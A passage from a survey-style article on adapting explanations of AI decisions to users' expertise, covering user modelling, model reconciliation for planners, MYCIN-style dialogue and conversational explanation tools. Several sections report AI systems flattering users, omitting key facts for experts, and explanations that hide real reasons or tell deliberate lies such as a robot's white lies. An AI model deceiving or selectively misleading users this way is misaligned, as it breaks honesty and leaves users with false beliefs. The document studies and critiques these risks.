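Kass and Finin compare two investors with the same finances, both of whom should buy growth stocks. When the program asks for yearly income, the first gives their salary, their spouse's salary and their investment income. The second gives only a salary, so the program must ask about the rest. GUMAC infers that the first investor understands how income affects the choice. This investor only needs to hear why stocks suit them better than bonds or real estate. The second also needs to hear that their income easily covers their debts, so their investments don't have to produce regular payments.

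These conclusions are defaults, which the program should drop if it meets evidence against them. An experienced investor who answers each question literally will look like a novice, and the program can correct that mistake only if later evidence contradicts it. The demonstration was also limited, because Kass and Finin translated the users' sentences into logic by hand and wrote the sample explanations themselves.

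Expertise can affect the kind of explanation as well as its length. Kass and Finin cite Cécile Paris, who compared encyclopedias for children and adults. The children's entries mostly described processes, while the adults' entries described an object's properties and parts. A child's entry on the telephone might explain how a voice travels from one handset to the other, while an adult's might list the microphone, speaker and circuits. Paris used this finding in a program called TAILOR. Changing the kind of description doesn't correct a wrong guess about the user's expertise, so a system still needs one of the other methods to estimate it.

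### Updating the estimate after every turn

*SNAPE-PM* (Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp, 2025) describes a program that explains a board game and estimates the user's expertise, mental load, attention and willingness to ask questions. Users can click a happy or unhappy face, type a question or do nothing, and the program uses probability theory to update its estimates after each turn.

The estimates affect both what the program explains and how. When it introduces a rule of the game, it can state the rule plainly or compare it with a rule of another game, such as chess. It predicts how well the user will understand each version, where E is estimated expertise from 0 to 1 and c is the complexity of the information from 1 to 3:

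- plain statement: 0.5 × (1 + 0.5E/c)
- comparison: 0.5 × (1 + E²/c)

The comparison has a higher predicted value than the statement when the user's expertise is above 0.5. For a simple rule and an expertise of 0.8, the predicted values are 0.82 for the comparison and 0.70 for the statement. At an expertise of 0.3, the statement has a slightly higher predicted value. The program also uses the user's estimated mental load to limit how much it explains at once. At a load of 0.6, it can give two simple pieces of information together or one of medium difficulty.

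Robrecht and colleagues tested the program on simulated users. A full explanation took about 135 turns for a user who usually gave positive feedback and about 482 for one who often signaled confusion. Another user, Luna, changed behavior every 30 turns. The program soon lowered its estimate of Luna's expertise when Luna was attentive but began to struggle. The estimate rose very slowly when Luna was inattentive and began to understand better, because Luna gave little feedback.

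This may be a serious problem with real people. In an earlier study, users listening to an artificial agent rarely gave feedback and asked far fewer questions than people do when a person explains something to them. An expert who gives little feedback could therefore receive many unnecessary explanations. The program also treats positive feedback as a sign of expertise, so a user who clicks the happy face out of politeness may get explanations that are too hard to follow.

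### Novice and expert versions from language models

A language model can rewrite an explanation for a novice or an expert without complexity scores or a separate user model. In *Explain-then-Process* (2025), grammar explanations for beginners gave practical cues, such as when to use "who" or "what," while those for experts used terms such as "long-distance dependencies." The beginner versions were slightly more useful, by about 1.9 percentage points, but the readers in this test were other language models.

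It is harder to tell whether the facts stay the same. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that models write more complex text for users they treat as experts, and proposes measuring this with reading-level formulas. One of them estimates the US school grade needed to understand a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

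Replacing "hypercalcemia" with "too much calcium in the blood" usually lowers the reading grade without removing information. Deleting a long warning can also lower the grade, but the user no longer gets the warning. The grade doesn't show which kind of change lowered it, and the paper acknowledges that differences in complexity may come from content as well as style.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models for advice on quitting smoking. Each question came from one of 12 invented people, ranging from a 16-year-old student to a retired pharmacist. The researchers then checked each reply for seven kinds of information, such as nicotine replacement, prescription drugs and withdrawal symptoms. The test shows what models leave out for different users, although the advice doesn't explain a machine's decision.

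Five of the six models gave self-described experts fewer facts than novices. Claude Sonnet had the largest drop, from an average of 4.17 facts to 2.74. When a 40-year-old lung specialist asked how to quit smoking, one of its replies discussed the shame that healthcare workers feel about the habit and included only two of the seven facts. GPT-5.5 was the exception, with an average of 4.72 facts for novices and 4.92 for experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote slightly more for experts while giving them fewer facts, so length was a poor guide to content.

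The models' answers may have been based on an assumption that experts already knew the basics, much like the explanations from Wallis and Shortliffe's program. Unlike that program's written rule, which anyone can inspect, a language model's assumption is hidden, and the user may not notice that anything is missing. Yousefi and colleagues point out that a lung specialist who smokes may know that a drug exists without ever having considered taking it.

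Expertise may not have caused the whole difference, because the invented experts also had different jobs and smoking histories from the novices. The researchers counted facts by searching for set phrases, so they may have missed facts in unusual wording. They tested models available in spring 2026, and developers have since released newer ones.

### Helping users understand or telling them what they like

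A system that adapts its explanations to what users know could also start telling them what they want to hear. For *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) interviewed nursing staff and AI experts about explanations. One expert warned of "complaisance," in which a model embellishes its answer to accommodate the user. Users might not notice this, since some of the nursing staff felt more confident after a short, confidently worded explanation even when they didn't fully understand the system's logic.

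The risk of choosing an explanation because the user will accept it predates language models. Kass and Finin distinguish explaining, which aims to give a person knowledge, from justifying, which aims to make them accept something. They advise basing a justification on facts and forms of argument that the user already accepts. This is sensible if it means starting from common ground, but a bank could use the same advice to pick whichever true reason for a refusal an applicant is least likely to dispute.

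Meske and colleagues would let a system omit secondary factors when explaining a decision to a novice, but would not let it give a reason that played no part in the decision. This prevents the system from inventing flattering reasons, but harmful omissions are still possible. They acknowledge that simplifying for novices may remove important qualifications, and that novices are the least able to notice when this happens.

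One safeguard is to fix the content before adapting the wording. Yousefi and colleagues tested a version they call a factual floor. They instructed each model to give every user the same core facts whenever relevant, but let it change the tone, vocabulary and examples. The table shows the average results. The fact counts exclude a question about quitting during pregnancy, for which the right advice is different.

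| Model | Facts without floor | Facts with floor | Words without floor | Words with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 4.10 | 4.66 | 194 | 248 |
| Claude Sonnet | 3.71 | 5.08 | 199 | 350 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.01 | 5.14 | 1,117 | 456 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.41 | 5.77 | 1,123 | 597 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.86 | 6.05 | 453 | 347 |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.14 | 5.53 | 622 | 296 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 gave more facts in fewer words, so fixing the content doesn't have to make an explanation longer. The gap between what novices and experts were told narrowed in three of the five models that had given experts less. Grok's replies shrank by half, but the share that mentioned health risks fell from 83% to 63%, although the instructions required this information. Part of the lost content was harmless, because Grok also stopped suggesting that people quit without help, a suggestion the instructions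 discouraged.

Someone still has to choose which facts to require. Requiring a minimum set of facts made models much more likely to name prescription drugs to teenagers, including drugs that US regulators have not approved for that age group. Yousefi and colleagues conclude that the required facts should depend on age but be the same for all users covered by the same medical guidance.

As a minimum, the lender in the previous section could give every user the same sufficient reason, such as a high income and no past default, and change only its wording. Wallis and Shortliffe's importance scores come close to this, but they guarantee a concept only to users below a certain level of expertise.

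Grok's results show that a model told to include certain facts may still omit them. Meske and colleagues recommend checking the finished text against the original system's output and withholding any statement that fails, but they have not tested this with users.

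## How can a system tell users only what they are missing?

An expertise score roughly shows how much a user knows, but not which facts they lack or have wrong. A more precise method, model reconciliation, compares the system's model of a task with the user's and sends only the corrections that make the system's decision look right to the user. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues developed the method for planning software, which works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal (*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, 2017).

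### Two models of the same task

A planning model lists the initial facts, the goal and the available actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions (facts that must hold before it) and effects (facts it makes true or false). A plan π is a sequence of actions meant to lead from the initial facts to the goal. Its cost in a model M, written C(π, M), is the total cost of its actions, or infinity if the plan doesn't work in that model. The plan is optimal in M if C(π, M) = C\*(M), where C\*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M.

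The system plans with its own model, S, while the user judges the plan by a different model, U. The plan is optimal in S, but it puzzles the user if

C(π, U) > C\*(U).

An explanation is a set of corrections to U. Each correction adds or removes one fact and must bring U closer to S, so the system can't correct the user with something its own model contradicts. If U′ is the user's model after the corrections, the explanation is complete when

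C(π, U′) = C\*(U′).

### The robot that tucks in its arm

The paper's example is Fetch, a wheeled robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving, or it may tip over. It must carry a block to another place. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move, and put the block down. The user expects the same plan without the tucking, because their model lacks three facts:

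- the arm rule: moving requires a tucked arm
- the torso rule: moving requires a lowered torso
- the tucking effect: tucking the arm also lowers the torso

Both models also contain a separate crouching action that only lowers the torso. If each action counts as 1 toward a plan's total, the possible explanations compare as follows.

| Corrections given | Cheapest plan in the user's new model | The robot's four-action plan |
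|---|---|---|
| none | 3 actions | one action too long |
| arm rule | 4 actions | optimal |
| torso rule | 4 actions | appears impossible |
| tucking effect | 3 actions | one action too long |
| arm rule, torso rule | 5 actions | appears impossible |
| arm rule, tucking effect | 4 actions | optimal |
| torso rule, tucking effect | 4 actions | optimal, tied with crouching |
| all three | 4 actions | optimal |

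A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that makes the robot's plan optimal in the user's model. To find it, the program tests the user's model with no corrections, then with one, then two, and so on. It saves time by first trying corrections that involve actions in the robot's plan or in the best plan under the user's current model. For Fetch, the search returns the arm rule.

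Later information can undo this explanation. If the user then learns the torso rule, they will think that the robot must both tuck its arm and crouch, so a plan without crouching will look impossible. A minimally monotonic explanation avoids this problem. It is the smallest set of corrections that keeps the plan optimal no matter which of the remaining corrections the user learns later.

The search for a monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction. It starts from the robot's model and looks for the largest set of facts that the robot can safely leave out:

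1. Leaving out the arm rule is safe.
2. Leaving out the torso rule is safe.
3. Leaving out the tucking effect is not, because the plan then appears impossible. The program can skip every larger omission that includes it.
4. Leaving out both rules is not safe either, because the user then sees no reason to tuck the arm.

The robot can therefore omit only one fact. Chakraborti and colleagues give the torso rule and the tucking effect as the explanation, but by their definition the arm rule and the tucking effect would be an equally good explanation.

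The minimally complete explanation includes only one of the three corrections, and the monotonic one includes two. The paper also reports tests on four larger problems of each type, using a user's model created by randomly deleting preconditions and effects.

| Type of problem | Full difference | Minimally complete | Minimally monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 10 | 2–3 | 3–5 |
| Rover | 10 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
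| Logistics | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 |

Explanations could leave out many differences for the first two types, but in logistics almost every difference mattered. The search can also be slow. For one block-stacking problem, finding a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. A faster approximate method gave three corrections for two logistics problems that needed five, so those explanations were incomplete.

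### How people give and use corrections

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in a follow-up also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, asked 22 people to play a rescue robot in a damaged building. Each participant explained 12 routes by marking corrections on a teammate's outdated map. The 12 people with no limit on length mostly marked every difference. The 10 who were told to use as little information as possible mostly gave minimally complete explanations. So people can explain this way, but they may not unless asked to be brief. Full explanations may have been more attractive in this study because the maps had few differences and participants had no time limit.

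In a second study, 27 people played the robot's commander. They saw 12 routes and judged whether each was the best possible or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Most of those who asked for an explanation judged the route correctly. However, the study had no comparison group that received another kind of explanation, and the researchers knew exactly which map each participant had.

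Participants also asked for explanations in about a third of the cases where the route was already the best one on their own map. The theory does not predict this, because it assumes that anyone with the right model can work out the best plan. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute the requests partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to the effort of comparing routes.

A robot can avoid explaining by doing what the user expects, but this may be inefficient. In the same study, the robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Routes that already looked best to the user needed no corrections but had a cost of 16.

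As with sufficient reasons, several sets of corrections can be equally short. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that users value some of these sets more than others.

### When the system does not know the user's model

The 2017 method assumes that the system has the user's model in the same format as its own. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would have to learn the user's model.

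An explanation can fail if the system guesses wrong about what the user knows. Suppose the Fetch robot's user already knows the torso rule, but the system assumes they don't. It explains the arm rule, and the plan still looks impossible to the user.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes one solution, "conformant" explanations, which work for every user model the system considers possible. For Fetch, giving both the arm rule and the tucking effect would satisfy users whether or not they know the torso rule.

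Alternatively, the system could ask, "Did you know that the robot has to lower its torso before it moves?" If the user says yes, the system only needs to explain the tucking effect; otherwise, it only needs to explain the arm rule. Either way, the question saves one correction. When there are many possible user models, though, the system has to ask many questions or give a lot of information, as *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) points out. That paper instead trains a stand-in for the user's model to predict how an explanation will affect the user.

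### Learning the user's model through argument

Model reconciliation also works for decisions that don't involve plans. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) describes a logical version in which the system and the user each have a set of statements. The decision follows from the system's statements but not from the user's. An explanation consists of the statements to add to the user's set and the statements to remove from it so that the decision follows from the revised set.

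Suppose a bank refuses anyone who missed both the February and March payments. An applicant knows the rule and remembers missing February, but believes the March payment arrived. The explanation replaces that belief with "you missed the March payment". A minimal sufficient reason would also include the missed February payment, which the applicant already knows about.

This version still needs the user's beliefs in advance. Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, let them emerge through argument instead. Their method allows four moves:

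- **Query:** the user asks why something is so.
- **Support:** the system gives an argument for it.
- **Refute:** either side gives a counterargument.
- **Understand:** either side acknowledges the other and has nothing to add.

Their worked example uses abstract symbols, but it could describe a loan application. The applicant asks why the bank refused, and the system cites missed payments and low savings. The applicant objects that they have a guarantor. The system replies that the guarantor doesn't qualify and, when asked why, says that the guarantor works only part-time. The applicant argues that this is wrong. The system has no counterargument, so both sides acknowledge that they understand, and the dialogue ends.

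Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every such dialogue ends and succeeds. It ends because each side has a finite number of arguments and can't repeat them. It succeeds only in the sense that the user can derive the decision from what the system has told them, though they may still disagree with it. In the example, the user's last objection goes unanswered. The proof also assumes that the user takes in the system's arguments as an account of what the system "knows."

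In a study with 97 participants, a household robot explained why it was disconnected from the internet. One group received a single explanation based on an assumed user model. The other group could choose from four follow-up questions.

| Group | Participants | Comprehension (out of 4) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue, all | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
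| Dialogue, one question asked | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, several questions asked | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

This large difference doesn't isolate the effect of dialogue, because the test asked about four separate problems with the robot, and people who asked more questions probably also received more of the answers. Each test question had four options, so guessing would give an average score of 1. The first group scored only 0.30, which suggests that something in the scenario steered them toward wrong answers.

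A system can also use dialogue to build a lasting model of the user. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) represents the user's beliefs as a set of possible models, each with a probability. When someone presents an argument, the program estimates the probability p that the user thinks it is true. It then adjusts the probabilities so that the models that agree with the argument total p and the others total 1 − p. In the paper's example, eight models start out equally likely and two agree with the system's argument. If p is 0.67, those two rise from 0.125 to 0.335 each, and the other six fall to 0.055 each.

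Because people express confidence differently, the program also learns how each user's ratings relate to probabilities. Tang and colleagues tested this on 184 people who debated with the program about whether a fictional venue suited a company event. After each round, participants ranked four views of the venue. The program predicted these rankings better than two older methods. Tailoring the program to each user helped in rounds two to four but gave no clear advantage in round five. Participants picked their counterarguments from lists, so the program didn't have to interpret free-form language.

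### Versions that use language models

Language models can translate between ordinary speech and a planner's formal model. In *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use one to run a dialogue that can correct the person's model, the robot's, or both. The dialogue starts when the person interrupts or does something the robot's model didn't predict. Earlier methods usually assumed that one model was right and the other had to change.

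Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a similar system for a robot arm on a wheelchair. It has no full user model, and treats the question itself as evidence of what the user believes. If a user asks, "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?", they presumably think that the robot has detected the cup and can pick it up. The language model then checks the robot's records in order:

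1. Is the object one of the types in the robot's database? If not, it tells the user so.
2. Can the robot already do what the user wants? If so, it tells the user that nothing is stopping it.
3. Has the robot detected the object in the current scene? If not, that is the explanation.
4. Is the action blocked by an unmet precondition? If so, it names the precondition. Otherwise, it tells the user that the robot hasn't been trained for the action.

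The system might report that the robot can't open a drawer because its records list the drawer as already open. If the user replies that the drawer is closed, the system will correct the record. Users can fix facts about the current scene this way, but they can't teach the robot a new skill.

Each answer comes from a record that controls what the robot can do, so it is more likely to be faithful than an explanation the language model makes up. But the language model still has to match the user's words to the right record. If it confuses two cups, it may give an accurate explanation about the wrong cup.

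### Using only what the user already accepts

Model reconciliation gives users facts they lack. In *Tailoring Explanations Through Conversation*, Luo, Studer and Dastani instead look for an explanation whose starting points and steps the user can already justify. They use justification logic, which records both the statements an agent accepts and the agent's reasons for accepting them. If a user has a reason t for A and a reason d for "A implies B," they can combine them into d · t, a reason for B. If either is missing, the combined reason has a gap. A user understands an explanation exactly when their reason for its conclusion has no gaps.

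The system first rules out explanations with a part it knows the user can't justify. Among the rest, it prefers the one with the fewest parts it is unsure about, and then the one with the fewest steps. After each explanation, the user indicates which parts they followed.

In the paper's example, a sick user asks a chatbot why they should drink more water. It answers that sickness causes fluid loss, and that drinking replaces the fluid. The user accepts that they are sick but doesn't see why this leads to fluid loss. Because they got stuck there, the chatbot doesn't learn whether they would accept the next step. Explaining how sickness causes fluid loss would take too long, so the chatbot instead says that sickness makes you thirsty, so you should drink. The user accepts both steps and the conversation ends.

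Luo and colleagues prove that the user will eventually be able to justify the conclusion if they can understand at least one of the system's explanations and truthfully report what they follow. The researchers haven't tested the method on people. It also can't supply an entirely new fact, so the Fetch robot's user could learn the arm rule only if it followed from things they already accepted.

Giving a different reason from the one the machine used is harmless when the user wants a good reason to drink water, but less so when they want to know why the machine recommended it. If the recommendation came from a rule about fluid loss, an explanation about thirst is plausible and perhaps true, but not faithful to the machine's decision process.

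### Corrections that hide the real reason

Model reconciliation has the same weakness. It only requires that the plan look optimal to the user after the corrections, so the corrections can leave out the system's reason for choosing it. In the Fetch example, explaining the torso rule and the tucking effect makes the plan look optimal, but leaves the user thinking that the robot could just as well have crouched. If the user later drives the robot themselves, they may lower its torso, leave its arm stretched out and tip it over.

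Shortening an explanation can also leave users with false beliefs. Suppose a robot avoids a short corridor because the floor is wet, while the user wrongly thinks the corridor is locked. The detour looks optimal in both the robot's model and the user's, so the system has nothing to explain, and the user approves of the route for the wrong reason. A search for the fewest corrections will leave in place any false belief that helps the plan look right. Sending every difference between the two models would correct the belief but make the explanation longer.

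A system could go further and create false beliefs. The rule that corrections must agree with the system's own model is a design choice, and *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) shows that dropping it can make explanations shorter. In the paper's example, a rescuer takes a long route because rubble blocks several places. A truthful explanation has to mention all of them, but the lie "the door on the left is blocked" would satisfy a teammate. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to get them to eat healthily.

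Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people about such cases. They were split on misleading a teammate, and most tolerant of it when the teammate was a robot. They were much more comfortable with a statement that was true but played no part in the planning, such as "the left and right blocks don't connect." When one person explained a route to another this way, only 15% objected. Support was even higher when a robot gave the explanation. Users may therefore not object to an unfaithful explanation as long as it is true.

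Language models make such explanations easy to produce. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) tested 13 models on writing explanations that make two apparently contradictory statements compatible. An explanation succeeds if a judge model finds that the second statement follows from the first once the explanation is added. This is a useful test of reasoning, but an explanation can pass it by inventing a fact. A system that combined this skill with a detailed user model could choose the invention a particular user was most likely to believe. Tang and colleagues already plan to use their learned user models to generate more persuasive arguments.

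## How should an explanation unfold over a conversation?

A system that must explain a decision in a single message has to guess which details the user can do without. In a conversation, it can give a short answer first and add to it on request. The first answer can then leave a lot out, as long as the rest is available and equally faithful.

### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

MYCIN, the antibiotics program of the 1970s, worked backward from a goal. To identify a bacterium, it looked for rules that could settle the question, then for the facts those rules required. It recorded every goal, every rule it tried and whether the rule succeeded. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe two commands for exploring this record. WHY moves up the chain of rules toward the program's goal, and HOW moves down toward the evidence.

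In their example, MYCIN asks a doctor whether the patient caught the infection in the hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program shows the rule it is working on. MYCIN has already established how the organism responds to a standard stain, that it is rod-shaped, and that it can live with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the patient also did not catch the infection in the hospital, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to a certain family of bacteria. If the doctor types WHY again, the program shows the next rule up, which uses the family to identify the organism.

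The doctor then asks HOW the program knows about the oxygen. It cites a rule that gave a certainty of 0.8 to this conclusion and 0.2 to the alternative that the organism lives without oxygen. When the doctor asks HOW it knows the stain result, it replies that the doctor supplied it in answer to question 11.

Each of MYCIN's replies covers only a rule or two, but the doctor can reach any part of the chain of reasoning. The replies are faithful to that reasoning because they come from the program's record of what it did. MYCIN can also use this record to answer contrastive questions, such as why it ruled out streptococcus. It replies that only one rule could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and that this rule requires a round organism, not a rod.

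However, users who go through the chain one rule at a time have to assemble the overall argument themselves. MYCIN could combine several rules into a summary if the user typed a number after WHY to set the level of detail. Wallis and Shortliffe report that users seldom did this, and suggest that the system should determine automatically when a summary would help.

MYCIN also made little use of what had already been discussed. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the project's members, notes that users had to spell out exactly what each question was about. The team found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come before.

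### Repairing an answer that failed

The system in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation* (Moore and Swartout, 1989) records its explanations as well as its reasoning. For each answer, it stores what the answer was meant to achieve, the plan it followed and any assumptions it made about the user. It uses this record to interpret the user's next question.

Paris, in *Explainable Expert Systems*, shows the method at work in a program that suggests improvements to code written in the programming language Lisp. The user wants code that is easier to maintain, and the program recommends replacing the command "setq" with "setf." The conversation then goes as follows:

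1. The user asks, "Why?" The program replies that it is applying changes that make code easier to maintain, and that this is one of them.
2. The user asks "Why?" again. MYCIN would have moved up to the next goal and explained why it was trying to make the code easier to maintain, which the user had requested in the first place. This program takes the question to be about its last statement. It explains that setf is more general, because setq can assign values only to simple variables.
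3. The user asks what a "generalized variable" is and receives a definition.
4. The user types, "Huh?" The record shows that the last answer was a definition, so the program tries a different strategy and gives examples.

The program's plan for recommending an action requires only the recommendation. Persuading the user to do it and making sure they know how are optional. The program gives only the recommendation at first, and tries to persuade the user when they ask why.

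To persuade the user, the system looks for goals that the replacement would serve. It finds six, ranging from making this particular replacement to improving the code in general. It chooses the most specific goal it has reason to think the user shares, which is to make the code easier to maintain. This avoids repeating reasoning the user already knows.

The rule keeps answers short but can make them nearly uninformative. The first reply to "Why?" is accurate but close to circular, and the user learns the actual reason, that setf is more general, only by asking again.

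Mistakes in the user model matter less if the program can repair its answers. If it wrongly assumes that someone knows a term, the user can just say "Huh?" to prompt a correction. They don't have to rate their expertise or work out what they failed to understand.

### What listeners infer from a short answer

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975 that people expect each other to follow certain rules, or maxims, in conversation. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. The maxim of quality is to avoid saying what you believe is false or what you lack evidence for. When a system explains decisions, the maxim of quality rules out unfaithful answers, and the maxim of quantity helps to choose among the rest.

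Listeners expect speakers to follow the maxim of quantity, so they also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. If a bank explains a loan refusal by saying, "You missed two payments," the applicant will probably infer that this was the only reason, even if their debts also counted against them.

A partial answer should therefore make clear that it is partial. "The main reason was the missed payments, but there was one other" takes only a few more words and gives the applicant something to ask about. Similarly, when several rules were relevant to a question, MYCIN often listed their numbers and prompted the user to choose which ones to see.

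### Rules for who can do what next

Other researchers have treated an explanation as a kind of game with permitted moves. *A dialogue system specification for explanation* (Walton, 2011) divides the conversation into an opening, an explanation stage and a closing. Its rules determine when someone can make a move, such as requesting or offering an explanation, and which moves can follow it.

Walton holds that an explanation succeeds when understanding passes from one person to the other. To test this, the conversation switches to an examination, where the explainer checks what the other person has understood. This is stricter than accepting "I understand," which people may say out of politeness or to end the conversation.

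*A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) bases its protocol on 398 real explanation dialogues of six types. The researchers noted which moves people made, how often and in what order. In the protocol, a question leads to an explanation, which the listener can accept, follow up with another question or dispute. This loop can repeat several times, a feature the researchers found missing from idealized models such as Walton's.

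Most of those dialogues did not involve explaining a machine's prediction, so Berman and Howes (2026) collected some that did in *Informing Design and Research Concerning Conversationally Explainable AI Systems*. Participants rated ten pieces of music, and a statistical model estimated their personality traits from the ratings. The participants then chatted in pairs. One acted as operator and could see the other's results, along with charts of how the model had reached them. The other had to get the results from the operator and try to understand what they were based on.

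The study produced 35 conversations among 74 people. The researchers rewrote the relevant parts as if the operator were a computer and identified 11 abilities such a system would need. The table shows six of them.

| What the user does | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| Asks why | Give the most relevant fact, general pattern or list of factors |
| Suggests a possible reason | Confirm or reject it |
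| Replies "ok" | Add the next reason, if there is one |
| Assumes something false | Point out the mistake |
| Asks for something the model can't provide | Admit that it has no information |
| Uses a term the system can't interpret | Name the term it doesn't understand |

Existing systems rarely point out false assumptions. In one conversation, a participant asked why they were neurotic, and the operator replied that their score was actually negative. A system that only listed the causes of neuroticism would have confirmed the mistake. Berman and Howes cite a review of 15 conversational systems, none of which could detect and correct a false assumption in a user's request.

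The operators also kept their answers short by leaving out the general rule behind a reason. For example, someone told that they scored high on openness because they prefer acoustic music can infer that the model associates the two. Leaving out the rule was safe in the study because the model was linear, so a stronger preference for acoustic music always moved the score in the same direction.

In a neural network, the effect of a fact may depend on other facts or reverse at higher values, so a listener who infers a simple rule may be wrong. Berman and Howes point out that a system generally can't obtain such rules from an opaque model. Adding conversation to existing explanation tools therefore won't necessarily let a system explain things the way people do.

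### Tying answers to the model

To answer faithfully, a system has to connect an ordinary question to something it can look up or compute. Scott and colleagues trace the question "When do you decide that an organism is a contaminant?" through MYCIN:

1. The program replaces each word with a standard synonym, using a dictionary of about 1,400 words. "Decide" becomes "conclude."
2. It compares the result with about 50 patterns and classifies the question as a request for rules.
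3. It scores the possible topics and keeps the strongest, which is whether an organism is a contaminant.
4. It searches for every rule that reaches a conclusion about this topic.
5. It lists the ten rules it finds and asks which ones the user wants to see.

TalkToModel uses the same general approach for models that learn from data. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes its three parts: a dialogue engine that interprets questions and writes replies, a component that runs the explanation methods, and a chat interface. The engine uses a language model trained to translate questions into formal operations.

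Suppose such a system answers questions about the invented lender, which approves a loan if 3 × income + 2 × no default + 1 × long job is at least 4. An applicant with a high income, a past default and a new job scores 3, so the lender refuses the loan. The applicant asks, "Would I have got it without the default?" The language model translates this into a query that changes "no default" from 0 to 1 for this applicant and reruns the lender's model. The score rises to 5, so the system replies that the lender would have approved the loan.

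Suppose the applicant then asks, "What about a longer job instead?" The system has to interpret "instead" as restoring the default before changing the job. The score is then 4, which is still enough for approval. If the system did not restore the default, it would calculate a score of 6 and also answer yes, and the applicant could not tell that it had answered a different question.

So running the model guarantees a correct answer to the query, but the query may not match the user's question. MYCIN reduced this risk by restating each WHY in full before answering it. The lender's system could similarly reply, "Yes, even with the default, a longer job would have been enough."

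In Slack and colleagues' evaluation, 73% of healthcare workers agreed that they would use TalkToModel over existing systems to understand a disease prediction model, and 85% of machine learning professionals agreed that it was easier to use. These figures suggest that people like asking questions in their own words, but they don't measure how often the system interpreted the questions correctly.

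A language model could also skip the query and write an explanation directly from the applicant's file. It could then answer any question, including ones for which no tool exists, but its reasons would not be based on the lender's model. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) avoids this by giving the language model a fixed set of explanation tools. The language model interprets the question and chooses a tool, ordinary code runs the tool on the model being explained, and the language model puts the result into words. It could still misdescribe a correct result.

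People make the same mistake when they explain a model freely. One operator in Berman and Howes' study told the other person that their openness score was low because they disliked loud, high-energy music. According to the model, they liked it, and the operator had probably misread the charts. Another operator attributed a slightly negative neuroticism score to the other person's lukewarm opinion of death metal, a factor the model did not use.

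General knowledge can also make an explanation more satisfying and less faithful. Berman and Howes discuss a system that explains why the length of a loan matters by saying that lenders feel more comfortable lending for shorter periods. The system takes such arguments from documents about lending, and they may be unrelated to why the model makes its prediction. They suggest that a system could offer both explanations from general knowledge and explanations from the model if it clearly labels the source of each.

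### When users read too much into an explanation

Even an accurate answer can lead users to false conclusions. Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants saw three kinds of explanation for one applicant:

- **Feature importance** shows how much each fact raised or lowered this applicant's score.
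- **A counterfactual** shows the smallest changes that would lead to a different outcome.
- **Response curves** show how the score would change if one fact varied and the others stayed the same.

The participants generally understood what each explanation showed. But when asked about something the explanation didn't show, they rarely realized the information was missing. Seven assumed the facts in the counterfactual were the most important ones, and all nine tried to judge importance from the shape of the response curves.

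The example of the invented lender shows why this can go wrong. More time in the job would reverse the refusal of the applicant who scored 3, so a counterfactual could be based on job length, even though job length has the least weight of the three facts.

Seeing all three explanations together didn't reliably correct these mistakes. One participant had wrongly used the curves to judge importance, and because they seemed to agree with the feature importance chart, took this as proof that the method was valid. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't solve the problem either, because it never told participants what was wrong with their inference.

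Xuan and colleagues then built the Explanation Navigator, which treats a question as a clue to how the user is interpreting the explanation on the screen. It follows four steps:

1. Identify what the user wants to know.
2. Check whether the current explanation can answer the question.
3. If it can't, explain why not.
4. Show an explanation that can, and explain why it is suitable.

Suppose a user looking at the response curves asks which fact matters most. The Navigator explains that each curve varies one fact while the others stay fixed, so the curves don't show how much each fact contributed to the current score. It then displays the feature importance chart. For the check in step 2, the Navigator uses written descriptions of what each method shows, how it works and what users can't conclude from it.

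The researchers tested the system on 316 people, who saw either feature importance or response curves. One group received only the explanation and a brief note. Another used a version that stopped after step 3, and a third used the full Navigator. Everyone then answered questions about new applicants without using the chatbot. The table shows how often they recognized that the explanation couldn't answer a question.

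| Explanation | No chatbot | Steps 1 to 3 | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
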